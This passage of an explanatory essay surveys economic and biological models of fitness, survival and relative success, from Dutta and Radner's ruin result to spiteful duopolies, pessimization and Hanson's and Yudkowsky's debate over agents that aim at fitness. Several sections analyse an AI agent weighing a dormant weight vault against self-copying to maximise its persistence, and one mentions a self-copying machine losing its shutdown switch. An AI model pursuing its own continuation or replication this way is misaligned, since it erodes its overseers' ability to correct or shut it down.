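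He also assumed that the total energy available to living things is roughly constant, so that one organism's gain is always a loss to others. If so, controlling more energy is the same goal as controlling a larger share of it. In an essay quoted by Bownds (2025), Vermeij and colleagues dispute this assumption, arguing that such steady-state models don't adequately explain why the power of living things has tended to increase over the history of life. If the total can grow, the two goals can conflict, as absolute and relative fitness can.

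### The claim that competition selects for profit

Firms, like the grass in a field, are hard to count, and economists usually measure a firm's success by its profit. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the economic system selects firms that make profits and removes those that make losses. He thought a firm only has to do better than its competitors to survive. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms generally behave as if they were rationally maximizing their expected returns, because those that do attract resources and grow, while the others lose resources. Managers don't have to intend this, just as brown animals can replace grey ones without intending to.

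In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Prajit Dutta and Radner (1999) tested the argument with a mathematical model and reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average. The manager can keep the earnings in reserve or pay them to the owners, and the firm fails when its reserve reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner first had to define profit. If profit meant the present value of the firm's earnings, a manager could maximize it by never paying the owners anything, since payments bring the firm closer to failure. Dutta and Radner found this unacceptable because investors would never get any return. They therefore defined profit as the expected value of all payments to the owners, with later payments discounted at the rate of interest. Their reason resembles the objection to counting unused energy, because a firm's money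 benefits its owners only when it is paid out to them.

### Why the most profitable policy leads to ruin

Suppose a firm has a reserve of *x* million dollars, which grows by *m* million a year on average, with variance *v*. If it never pays anything out, the chance that the reserve ever reaches zero is

exp(−2*mx*/*v*).

For example, if *m* is 1 and *v* is 9, earnings typically differ from the average by about $3 million a year. With a reserve of $5 million, the chance of ruin is about 33 percent. To lose $15 million, the firm has to lose $5 million three times over, and each loss has the same 33 percent chance of ever happening. The chance of ruin with a reserve of $15 million is therefore 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 4 percent. The firm may never be ruined, because its reserve tends to grow, and a larger reserve is less likely to run out.

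A manager who maximizes profit limits the firm's reserve. Each dollar in reserve makes ruin less likely, but the benefit shrinks as the reserve grows, until a dollar kept in the firm is worth less to the owners than a dollar paid out to them. Dutta and Radner prove that the best policy is to pay the owners nothing while the reserve is below a ceiling and to pay out everything above it.

Ruin is then certain. Each time the reserve is at the ceiling, a long run of losses may take it to zero before it returns. The chance may be small, but it doesn't shrink over time, because the reserve can't grow past the ceiling. If the chance is one percent each time, the firm has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred times and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving a thousand. Dutta and Radner show that the average time to failure is also finite.

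At a five percent interest rate, the best ceiling in the example is about $12 million. The table compares four policies for a firm that starts with that amount.

| Policy | Expected present value of payments | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | 0 | 93% |
| Pay $0.5 million a year | $8.8 million | 74% |
| Pay $0.9 million a year | $13.6 million | 23% |
| Pay everything above $12 million | $20 million | 0 |

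The most profitable firm lasts about 48 years on average. If the interest rate were one percent, its owners would be more willing to wait for their money. The best ceiling would then rise to about $26 million and the average life to about 1,550 years, but ruin would still be certain.

Managers in the full model can also choose how risky the business is. When the reserve is near zero, a manager who maximizes profit chooses the same mix of average earnings and risk as one who cares only about survival, so an observer who saw only firms close to bankruptcy couldn't tell the two apart. When the reserve is at its ceiling, the profit maximizer chooses the highest average earnings, whatever the risk.

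Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, extended the result to firms whose earnings and risks depend on their size. He also found that if something limits how fast a firm can pay out money, and its average earnings exceed that limit, its reserve can rise far above the ceiling, and even a profit maximizer may survive forever.

### Whether investors would fund anyone else

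Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that doesn't maximize profit can still raise money if it offers investors at least as much as they could get elsewhere. Friedman could object that investors will only finance firms that maximize profit, so the others will never start. But suppose the firm in the table needs $12 million from investors, who could get expected payments worth $13 million elsewhere. If the firm pays out $0.9 million a year, its expected payments are worth $13.6 million, so it can raise the money without maximizing profit. The most productive firms can do this when they are too few to absorb all the available funds, because investors then have to put some money into less productive firms, and what those firms pay determines what investors can get elsewhere.

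If new firms of both kinds keep appearing, profit maximizers eventually become a negligible fraction of all firms. For example, suppose that 100 firms are founded each year, of which 50 follow the most profitable policy and 50 pay out $0.9 million a year. The number of profit maximizers settles at about 2,400, because each lasts 48 years on average. About 12 of the steady payers founded each year will never fail, and these accumulate until they outnumber the profit maximizers after about two centuries.

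Selection works slowly here, and most of the firms observed in the first few decades could still be maximizing profit. The result also fails if anyone can copy the most productive kind of firm instantly and without limit, since nobody would then invest in a firm that offered less. Dutta and Radner add that owners might refinance a failing firm, at least until doing so became too expensive, and that shareholders might take over a firm that hoards cash. They also suggest, based on preliminary work, that competition for customers guarantees neither that profit maximizers will win nor that they will fail.

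### When a firm's payments found new firms

The firms in this model don't reproduce, and new ones arrive at a fixed rate regardless of how much money earlier firms have paid out. Every animal is also certain to die, but biologists don't call it unfit for that reason if it leaves enough young first.

A firm that follows the $12 million policy pays out an average total of about $60 million before it fails, enough for its owners to found five more firms like it. Suppose that owners pool their payments and put everything into new firms with the same policy, and that the firms' risks are independent. Although each profit-maximizing firm is certain to fail, the number of such firms then grows by about 11 percent a year, compared with about 6 percent for firms that pay out $0.9 million a year.

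This reverses Dutta and Radner's result only while owners can keep founding equally productive firms, which their model doesn't allow. A large reserve is more valuable if there is room for only a few such firms, or if one disaster could ruin them all. As with the baking company, the best choice depends on what the manager counts. The firm itself needs a large reserve, but the owners' capital, or a policy that new firms can adopt, may do better if the firm fails.

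### People who keep too much cash

Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested how people handle this conflict by giving laboratory subjects a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, much as in Dutta and Radner's model. Subjects could withdraw earnings at almost any moment, but withdrawing too much risked bankruptcy. In one version, the policy with the highest expected earnings also gave a good chance of survival, and subjects moved decisively toward it. In the other, earnings and survival conflicted sharply, and subjects persistently kept more cash than would have maximized their expected earnings.

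Caution about money does not explain this hoarding, because subjects could still lose cash they kept in the reserve but not cash they had withdrawn. In an online supplement, Oprea compares the spread of earnings at different withdrawal thresholds and finds that hoarding exposed subjects to more earnings risk than the best policy would have. He attributes the hoarding to a widespread bias toward survival, which remained when he varied the feedback, the parameters and the way he described the task.

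Keeping too much cash doesn't have to be very expensive. In the worked example, raising the ceiling from $12 million to $20 million would cost the owners about 18 percent of the expected value of their payments, but the firm would last about 345 years on average instead of 48. Oprea's subjects behaved somewhat like managers who make this trade, though they had no firm to preserve. Their behavior is evidence against the idea that people naturally maximize profit, but it doesn't show that a market would favor their bias, because successful policies couldn't spread in the experiment.

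### Which investors accumulate wealth

Dutta and Radner ask which firms go bankrupt. An investor can avoid bankruptcy and still end up with an ever smaller share of the economy. The Kelly rule covers only the choice of what to invest in. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, Lawrence Blume and Easley (2006) studied who keeps a share in the long run when people also choose how much to consume.

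Their main result applies to economies in which no one can gain unless someone else loses, as happens when markets are complete and people can bet on or insure against every possible event. Whether someone keeps a share then depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitude to risk. In an economy of limited size, two people who are equally patient and agree on the correct odds can trade to a stable division of its resources, even if one of them is much more cautious.

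For example, suppose two investors with logarithmic utility from consumption bet with each other on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. One knows this, and the other thinks the coin is fair. If they are equally patient, then after 100 tosses with 60 heads, the accurate investor's consumption has risen about 7.5-fold relative to the other's. But suppose the mistaken investor is more patient, and values consumption in the next period at 98 percent of consumption now, while the accurate one values it at only 95 percent. Then over the same tosses, the mistaken investor's consumption about triples relative to the accurate one's, and the accurate investor eventually has almost nothing.

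All else equal, the market favors people who learn from evidence by Bayes's rule, if they initially considered the truth possible. Among these people, it favors those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because they make fewer costly mistakes while learning.

The result can fail if markets are incomplete. Someone who exaggerates the risk of losing their job and can't insure against it may save a great deal and end up richer than a neighbor who judged the risk correctly. Blume and Easley find that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives, and the market no longer reliably selects for accurate beliefs. They later showed that the conditions for long-run survival in this and earlier work are necessary but not sufficient, so an investor can meet them and still disappear.

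An agent that wants to own as much as possible should learn the odds and put off spending, because unspent money continues to earn more. An agent that always put off spending would never spend anything on copies, customers or its owners, so its wealth would only produce more wealth.

### Lasting instead of multiplying

Some philosophers think biologists should count persistence itself as part of fitness. Peacock (2011) argues that fitness should refer to whatever properties of organisms, including the ability to cooperate, explain survival in the broadest sense, and not merely describe reproductive success. An agent that adopted this view would still need a way to measure persistence.

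One candidate is W. S. Cooper's expected time to extinction, the average time until an organism's last descendant dies. If a line of descent has a one in a thousand chance of dying out each year, its expected time to extinction is a thousand years. The measure doesn't depend on how many descendants are alive at any moment. Because it is an average, it can favor gambles. A line with a one percent chance of lasting a million years, and otherwise no future, scores 10,000 years, twice as much as a line that is sure to last 5,000 years.

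Cooper's measure also can't distinguish between lines that have some chance of lasting forever, because their average survival time is infinite. In the table of four firms, the one that pays nothing has a 93 percent chance of never failing, and the one that pays $0.9 million a year has a 23 percent chance. Both have an infinite expected time to failure, so the measure ranks both above the profit maximizer, whose expected time is 48 years, but can't rank one above the other.

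Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg defined fitness as solving the environment's design problems. Bouchard later proposed measuring it by comparing how well lineages persist, in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008). He had in mind clonal plants, colonies and ecosystems. According to Pierrick Bourrat, in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, Bouchard's main reason was that some organisms don't reproduce at all, yet it would be odd to say they have no fitness.

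Bourrat uses expected offspring for things that reproduce and persistence for things that don't. He adds that a fair comparison has to cover the same period and environment. For example, asexual organisms tend to have more offspring than sexual ones in the short run, because every one of them can bear young, but sexual species tend to last longer. Bourrat suggests this is because the environment changes more over long periods, and sexual organisms do better when it changes. An agent that measured its persistence over ten years in a stable environment could therefore misjudge how well it would persist over the next thousand.

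The biologist W. Ford Doolittle went further and argued that natural selection can work through survival alone. Suppose there are 1,000 objects that never reproduce. Half have a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in each period, and half have a 1 percent chance. After 20 periods, about 61 of the fragile objects and 409 of the sturdy ones remain, so the sturdy share has risen from 50 to 87 percent. A feature that helps objects survive has become more common without any reproduction.

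Doolittle wanted to apply this to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life on Earth helps keep the planet habitable. Biologists had objected that selection couldn't have produced this, because the Earth has only one biosphere and it has no offspring. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, Doolittle replies that evolutionary theory can legitimately count differences in persistence as well as in reproduction. The longer something lasts, the more chances it has to acquire further features that help it last.

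In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) distinguish this selection by survival from sequential selection, in which one system repeatedly collapses and recovers. Unstable arrangements end quickly and stable ones last, so the system spends most of its time in a stable state. Neither process works like reproduction, which can spread a useful change to millions of descendants, each of which may improve on it. A single system that makes a fatal change has no relatives to carry on.

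### A vault that never grows

Suppose a trust keeps one copy of an AI agent's weights in a vault. The trust has a large fortune but spends all the income on guards, power and repairs. It never runs the agent, makes another copy or expands. It has a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed each year.

The vault has no expected offspring, and its profit by Dutta and Radner's definition is zero because its owners receive no payments. Van Valen would classify its fortune as an unused reserve and its income as upkeep, so it has no expansive energy, now or later, and its fitness is zero. An agent that only wanted to control a large fortune might still be satisfied with it. A dormant seed differs from the vault because it may germinate and grow, and energy it will use in the future counts.

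The vault does much better on persistence, with about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. Suppose a single running copy of the agent instead has a five percent chance of being destroyed each year and a ten percent chance of making another copy, and every copy it makes has the same chances. If the copies' risks are independent, this line has only about a 50 percent chance of surviving the century, because all the copies could easily be destroyed while there are still few of them. But if the line survives, it will probably have so many copies that they are very unlikely to all be destroyed. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is therefore still about 50 percent, while the vault's has fallen to 37 percent.

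An agent that wants the best chance of existing at a given date should therefore choose the vault for dates up to about 690 years away and the growing line for later ones. Cooper's measure gives the vault a thousand years and the growing line infinity, because the line has an even chance of never dying out if there is always room for more copies. So an agent that cared only about lasting could still have reason to multiply, unless all its copies depended on the same provider or shared a fatal flaw.

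The assumption that the vault's risk stays constant is also optimistic. Palmer and Feldman's *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* begins with the point that a lineage must sometimes change to survive for a long time. It adds that a tendency to produce useful variations doesn't predict success by itself, because harmful variations matter too. A vault that never changes avoids harming itself through change, but over several centuries its currency may become worthless, its locks obsolete and its file format unreadable. The trustees could deal with this if they were allowed to reinvest the money, move the vault and convert the file. But they could then also spend the fortune on something else, and the agent, which never runs, could not object.

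## Market share and success that depends on competitors

The vault has no competitors, so its survival depends only on its guards, its upkeep and luck. Most firms and animals have rivals, and how well a policy works depends on what those rivals do. Market share measures a firm's sales as a fraction of all sales in the market, including its rivals' sales, so it is a form of relative fitness.

Biologists describe how shares change with the replicator equation. If a type has share *x* and grows at rate π, while the population as a whole grows at the average rate π̄, then

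d*x*/d*t* = *x* (π − π̄).

This is the continuous version of the earlier formula *p* × *W* / *W̄*. If a firm has 20 percent of a market and its sales grow by 15 percent a year while the market grows by 10 percent, its share rises at about one percentage point a year. Only the difference between the two rates matters, so the share would rise just as fast if the firm shrank by 10 percent a year and the market by 15.

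A company's market share can rise while its sales fall, if the market shrinks faster than its sales do. Suppose a maker of photographic film sells $20 million a year in a $100 million market. Its sales fall by 10 percent a year and the market's by 20 percent. After five years, its share has risen from 20 to 36 percent, but its sales have fallen below $12 million. A manager who maximized market share would stay in film, while one who maximized sales would look for another product.

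### A firm that gives up profit to hurt its rival

Dutta and Radner doubted that competition selects for profit, because the most profitable policy ends in bankruptcy. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) had already given a different reason, which applies to firms large enough to affect the price (firms with market power).

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price in dollars is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs $10 to make. A firm that produces *q* units while its rival produces *r* earns

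*q* × (90 − *q* − *r*).

If the rival produces 30, the firm earns the most by also producing 30. Two profit maximizers therefore each produce 30, sell at $40 and earn $900. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because each firm is doing the best it can given what the other does.

If one firm raises its output to 45 while the other stays at 30, the price falls to $25. The larger firm's profit falls by $225 to $675, but its rival's falls by twice as much, to $450, so the larger firm is now ahead. Schaffer calls such behavior spiteful. The spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized its profit, but more likely to survive than its competitor.

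The difference between the two profits is (*q* − *r*) × (90 − *q* − *r*). If *q* is 45, this becomes (45 − *r*)², which is never negative, so a firm that produces 45 units earns at least as much as its rival, whatever the rival produces. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) follows Schaffer in using this property to define an evolutionarily stable strategy for two players. If both firms produce 45, the price equals the unit cost and neither makes a profit. A firm that then cut its output to 22.5 would raise its own profit to about $506, but its rival would earn about $1,013.

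Duersch and colleagues give a more extreme example. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get four points each, and if both choose B, they get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets two points and the other gets one. A player always gets fewer points by choosing B than by choosing A, but B is the only stable strategy in Schaffer's sense, because a player who chooses B never scores lower than the other player.

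"Relative success" also needs a more exact definition, because it could mean the largest lead over a rival or the largest share of the combined profit. Both firms in the duopoly earn the same amount per unit, so a firm's share of their combined profit equals its share of their combined output. If the rival produces 30, a firm gets its largest lead in dollars by producing 45, which gives it 60 percent of the profit. Producing 59 would raise its share to 66 percent, but it would earn only $59 and its rival $30. An agent that maximized its share would therefore increase output almost to the point where neither firm earned anything.

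### How imitation leads to the same output

Firms can reach the spiteful output without intending to hurt anyone. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, modeled identical firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous round and occasionally try a different output at random. In the long run, they nearly always produce the amount at which the price equals the cost of one more unit, which is 45 each in the duopoly.

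While the price is above the unit cost, every unit sold brings in a profit, so the firm with the largest output earns the most and the others copy it. If the price falls below the unit cost, every unit loses money, so the firm with the smallest output loses the least and the others copy that firm instead. Suppose two firms each produce 30 units and one tries 35. It earns $875 and its rival $750, so the rival also moves to 35, and both then earn $700. If one firm keeps trying a higher output and the other keeps copying it because it earns more, their profits can fall from $900 each to nothing.

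The result depends on the firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that it fails if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs. That firm can move slightly away from the competitive output and still earn the most. The others then copy it because they mistake its cost advantage for a better choice of output. If firms can adjust their output in small enough steps, they spend some of the time at every possible shared output level. In simulations, average profits were more than 35 percent higher than with equal costs.

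Apesteguia and colleagues tested this on students in London, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students didn't know how their earnings depended on their choices, but they saw what the others chose and earned. The Nash equilibrium output was 30 each and the competitive output was 40. Average output was about 34 with equal costs and 35 with unequal costs, and profits were about 40 percent below the equilibrium level in both cases. The theory predicts that unequal costs soften competition, but they didn't here. The most common choice was 40, though some students may have chosen it only because it was the highest number available. Two earlier experiments give better evidence that imitation matters. Their subjects settled on the Nash equilibrium if they had only the information they needed to work out their best reply, and competed harder if they also saw how their rivals were doing.

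Other evolutionary models of a duopoly favor collusion. In Dixon, Wallis and Moss's *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, each type of firm follows a rule for setting its output in response to the other firm's previous output, and there is strong pressure toward collusion when the more successful rules spread according to the replicator equation. In the duopoly above, two colluding firms would each produce 22.5 and earn about $1,013. The replicator equation compares a rule's success with the population average, so a rule can gain when both it and its opponent do well.

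### When relative success decides who survives

Spite helps a firm if its survival depends on doing better than the rival it hurts. Suppose 1,000 towns each have a duopoly like the one above, and one firm in one town produces 45 units instead of 30. It earns $675 and its local rival $450, but the firms in the other 999 towns still earn $900 each. If investors move their money to the most profitable firms anywhere, the spiteful firm loses investment to the firms in the other towns. But if the richer firm in each town eventually buys the poorer one, the spiteful firm takes over its rival.

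*Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models both situations and those in between. When two individuals meet, one of them may switch to the other's type. In the standard replicator equation, the chance of a switch depends on how well each type does on average against the whole population. Morgan and Steiglitz let it depend partly on the result of that one encounter, with a weight α between zero and one. Selection then favors individuals that act as if they were maximizing their own payoff minus α times their opponent's. In the duopoly, each firm would produce 90/(3 − α) units. If α is zero, each produces 30 and earns $900. If α is one half, each produces 36 and earns $648, and if α is one, each produces 45 and earns nothing.

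Morgan and Steiglitz's own example is a contest between hawks, which fight, and doves, which share. A resource is worth 0.4, and two hawks that fight lose a total of 0.6 between them. In simulations with 1,000 animals, the number of hawks settled at 667 when α was zero, 815 when it was 0.1 and 1,000 when it was 0.2. They expect α to be small in real animal populations, because an animal's success normally depends on many encounters.

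A firm's survival may also depend on an absolute amount of money. Suppose each firm owes its bank $500 a month and closes if it can't pay. If both produce 30 units, both survive. If one produces 45, it earns $675 and can pay, but its rival can't. The survivor can then keep producing 45 units, sell them at $55 each and earn $2,025. If the monthly payment were $700, the same move would close both firms. If it were $400, both would survive and the spiteful firm would just lose $225 a month. These figures assume the rival doesn't react, but a firm that visibly committed itself to a high output might persuade its rival to cut back.

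### Lifetime offspring or growth rate

When success depends on competitors, selection may not maximize anything. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, worked out when it does. They start from invasion fitness, the long-run growth rate of a rare newcomer in the environment that the established type has created. The established type is part of that environment, eating food and taking up space, while the newcomer is too rare to affect it. A newcomer with positive invasion fitness can spread. The established type's own growth rate is zero, because its numbers neither rise nor fall in the long run.

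Biologists often assume that selection maximizes one of two simpler quantities, the number of offspring in a lifetime or the growth rate. Suppose an early breeder has three offspring after one period and then dies, while a late breeder has four after two periods and then dies. The late breeder has more lifetime offspring, but its line grows fourfold every two periods, equivalent to doubling each period, while the early breeder's line triples each period.

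Early breeders therefore do better while there is plenty of room. Once the environment is full, the result depends on which ages crowding kills. Suppose it kills the same fraction of every age group in each period. A type can persist only if each individual leaves at least one surviving offspring on average. An early breeder must survive one period, so it needs a survival rate of at least 1/3, because 3 × 1/3 = 1. A late breeder must survive two periods, so it needs a rate of at least 1/2, because 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1. Early breeders multiply until the survival rate falls to 1/3, which is too low for late breeders, so the late breeders die out.

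Now suppose that crowding kills only newborns, for example because there are too few nests, and every newborn that finds a nest lives long enough to breed. The early breeders still need a survival rate of 1/3, but the late breeders now need only 1/4. Late breeders multiply until only 1/4 of newborns survive, and the early breeders die out.

| | Early breeder | Late breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring in a lifetime | 3 | 4 |
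| Growth factor per period | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest survival rate it can endure if crowding kills at every age | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lowest survival rate it can endure if crowding kills only newborns | 1/3 | 1/4 |

So selection maximizes the growth rate in one case and lifetime offspring in the other, and an agent would have to know how crowding works to choose between them. In both cases, the winner is the type that can endure the worst environment. Metz and colleagues prove that wherever evolution maximizes some property of the competing types, it also minimizes some measure of how good the environment is for them. They call this a pessimization principle. The winning type makes conditions worse until no other type can live in them. In the simplest standard model of infectious disease, for example, the winning strain is the one that can persist with the fewest susceptible hosts (Lion and Metz 2018,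 *Beyond R0 Maximisation*).

For evolution to maximize anything, it must be possible to give each type *X* a score ψ(*X*) and each environment *E* a score φ(*E*), so that a rare newcomer spreads exactly when

ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*) > 0.

A type with a higher score then does better in every environment that any of the types could create. The score need not be lifetime offspring or growth rate. Suppose crowding reduces the food supply to a fraction *f* of its full amount, and all individuals breed after one period and then die. A delicate type leaves 8 × *f*³ offspring and a hardy type leaves 4 × *f*^1.5. With full food, the delicate type leaves eight offspring and the hardy type four, so the delicate type has both more lifetime offspring and a higher growth rate. But the delicate type needs at least half the full food supply to replace itself, while the hardy type needs only about 40 percent, so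 the hardy type wins. If *a* is the number of offspring with full food and *b* is the power of *f*, Metz and colleagues show that evolution in such a model maximizes (ln *a*)/*b*, which is 0.69 for the delicate type and 0.92 for the hardy one.

They think these conditions are rare in nature and appear often in published models because of how researchers build the models. Lion and Metz reach a similar conclusion about diseases. Differences between hosts, multiple infections and partial immunity between strains all tend to make the environment affect strains in more than one way, so a single score is no longer enough. If a single score were enough, diversity would not last, because the highest-scoring strain would displace all the others.

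### Three strains that beat one another

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and co-authors reported an experiment with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a poison that kills a sensitive strain. A resistant strain survives the poison and outgrows the strain that makes it, because making poison slows growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance also slows growth. On a surface, where cells compete mainly with their neighbors, each strain spread into patches of the strain it could displace, and all three persisted. In a well-mixed flask, the poison killed off the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the poison-making one.

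No score can rank these strains so that the winner of each pairing always has the higher score. The poisoner beats the sensitive strain, the resistant strain beats the poisoner, and the sensitive strain beats the resistant strain, so the sensitive strain's score would have to be higher than itself. An agent that could become any of the three would have no best choice without knowing its competitors.

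Duersch and colleagues prove that when two players choose from the same finite list of strategies, at least one strategy is safe from being beaten unless every strategy loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the duopoly, an output of 45 is safe, but none of the three strains is. A fourth strain that could beat the other three would be safe, even though those three would still form a cycle.

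### Fisher's theorem and the organism as an agent

Many biologists nevertheless describe selection as maximizing fitness. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates several claims they might mean. One is that selection always increases a population's average fitness. Another is that selection eventually leads each organism to do what is best for its own fitness.

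Selection can lower a population's average fitness, although Fisher's theorem seems to rule this out because it equates the rise in average fitness with a variance, which can't be negative. For example, suppose a population contains ordinary animals and grabbers, which take food from everyone, and offspring are the same type as their parent. If *p* is the share of grabbers, an ordinary animal leaves 2 − *p* offspring and a grabber leaves 2.2 − *p*. When half the animals are grabbers, ordinary animals leave 1.5 offspring, grabbers leave 1.7 and the average is 1.6. In the next generation, the grabbers' share rises to about 53 percent and the average falls to 1.575. The average is 1.2 once all the animals are grabbers, compared with 2 in a population without any.

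In 1972 George Price suggested an interpretation that makes the theorem true even in cases like this. Fisher's increase is the change that would have occurred if each gene's effect on fitness had stayed the same. In the example, if ordinary animals and grabbers still left 1.5 and 1.7 offspring after the grabbers' share rose, the average would be about 1.606. The theorem predicts exactly this increase of 0.006, but the average actually falls by 0.025 because the additional grabbers leave less food for everyone.

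Okasha defended the theorem's biological importance in 2008 by treating this partial change as the effect of selection in a constant environment. On this reading, a gene's environment includes all the other genes in the population. Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment of this kind when the effects of genes depend on how common they are, because selection changes how common they are. He thinks Okasha's version means only that average fitness rises when the complications are absent, which biologists already knew. The theorem is little help to an agent for the same reason. The agent and its successors have to live in the environment that their success creates.

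The biologist Alan Grafen has argued for the other claim, about individual organisms. Behavioral ecologists often treat an animal as if it were an agent choosing the option that would maximize its own fitness. They assume only that selection tends to produce the behavior such an agent would choose, not that the animal reasons. In his Formal Darwinism project, Grafen tries to justify this approach by linking the mathematics of changing gene frequencies to the mathematics of optimal choice. The approach can hold even when average fitness is low. In the duopoly, two firms that produce 30 each are both making their most profitable choice given the other's output, even though both would earn more if both produced less.

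Birch concludes that Grafen's results don't establish a biologically significant maximization principle. Genetics can prevent some organisms from having the best available trait, as with the sickle cell gene. Suppose that where malaria is common, people without the gene have 80 percent of the fitness of people with one copy, and people with two copies have 20 percent. The population settles at 64 percent of newborns with no copy, 32 percent with one and 4 percent with two. The fittest type remains a minority because two parents with one copy each also have children with none or two.

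Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops like this one before it reaches its final stop. In time, a mutation might give everyone the protection that a single copy gives. At the final stop, each organism would be doing the best it could given what the others did. Birch accepts this only where the environment stays the same for long enough and the necessary mutations occur. Theory alone can't show whether those conditions hold. He recommends looking for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions were met when a particular trait evolved.

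### Responding to the present population

Even without a fixed quantity to maximize, an agent can estimate how well each option would do against its present competitors and choose the best. Suppose it can act like any of the three bacterial strains, and that a strain's growth rate is the share of competitors it beats minus the share that beat it. If 60 percent of the competitors are sensitive, 30 percent are poisoners and 10 percent are resistant, the poisoner has a growth rate of 0.5, the sensitive strain −0.2 and the resistant strain −0.3, so the agent should act like the poisoner. If resistant competitors later make up 60 percent and the others 20 percent each, the sensitive strain has a growth rate of 0.4, the resistant strain 0 and the poisoner −0.4, so the agent should switch to acting like the sensitive strain.

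The agent still has to decide what counts as doing well. If a rival produces 30 units, the agent should produce 30 to maximize its own profit, but 45 to maximize its lead over the rival. Invasion fitness is also a reliable guide only while the agent is too small to affect its environment. A firm with half the market changes the price when it changes its output, so it has to predict the environment its choice will create.

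Timing can matter as much as size. If the agent takes so long to become a poisoner that most of its competitors are resistant by then, it has chosen the worst of the three options. It could instead split its copies equally among the three strains. Their average growth rate would then be zero whatever the competitors did, so the agent would neither gain from a good forecast nor lose from a bad one.

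## Whether selection favors agents that aim at fitness

The three bacterial strains displace one another without aiming at anything. Hanson expects that creatures that do aim at fitness will eventually displace those that don't, and in *On Evolved Values* he calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. His argument assumes that selection will continue and be strong enough to change what agents want. It also assumes that when environments vary, an agent that wants descendants in the abstract will leave more of them than an agent with a collection of inherited desires. If both assumptions are true, and successors inherit their parents' goals, the abstract goal spreads.

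### How faithfully firms copy themselves

Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely, because it operates wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied by asking how much selection this produces. He used an equation by George Price, who also reinterpreted Fisher's theorem:

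change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. In the toy population of brown and grey animals, brown counts as 1 and grey as 0. Brown animals have a relative fitness of 4/3 and grey ones 2/3, which gives a covariance of 1/6. The brown share rises by the same amount, from 1/2 to 2/3. But this form of the equation holds only if offspring resemble their parents.

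Firms sometimes found other firms, but Yudkowsky argues that the new ones don't resemble their parents closely enough for selection to accumulate over many generations. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into the new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate for only about four generations. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a three percent advantage stays intact for the 768 generations it needs to spread. Another gene that depends on it can then arise.

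For example, suppose half of all firms have a useful routine. Each firm with the routine founds two new firms, each firm without it founds one, and the parent firms then close. If every new firm copies its parent, nearly all firms soon have the routine. If only half of the new firms copy their parents, and the rest toss a coin to decide whether to adopt the routine, the share of firms with it never rises above about 64 percent. In that case, if twenty such routines spread independently, a design that needed all twenty would appear in only about one firm in 7,400.

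Bankruptcy still removes incompetent firms, so the firms that survive are better on average than all the firms founded. Yudkowsky compares them to stars. We are less likely to see a star that burns out quickly, but a long-lived star doesn't pass its longevity on to other stars. He thinks the complex features of firms come mainly from human planning, and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which plans work.

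Computers can copy software exactly, which solves the problem of inheritance but may leave no variation for selection to act on. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that changing a single bit would scramble them completely. The machines would then be identical, apart from rare assembly errors that they might pass on by other means. Ten million exact copies of an AI model likewise have no differences in design.

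A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a single step of selection can have dramatic results. If one self-copying machine lost its shutdown switch, its descendants could multiply exponentially without becoming more complex. This case is a closer match to Hanson's prediction than the evolution of a complicated organ is. Engineers may have other reasons to build agents that can plan, and selection would then only need to spread one goal among them.

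Suppose one agent in a million aims at fitness and leaves five percent more successors per generation than the others. If all its successors inherit the aim, half the population has it after about 283 generations. If one successor in a hundred loses the aim, the share that has it levels off at 79 percent. If one in twenty loses it, the aim dies out, because the losses outweigh the advantage.

AI systems could make such losses rare. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that they need not age or die, that they can use digital error correction, and that people may be able to reset them if their goals drift. But these methods preserve any goal equally well, so a civilization could use them to keep its present values and prevent the change that Hanson predicts.

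### Whether competition will continue

Assadi considers futures in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases.

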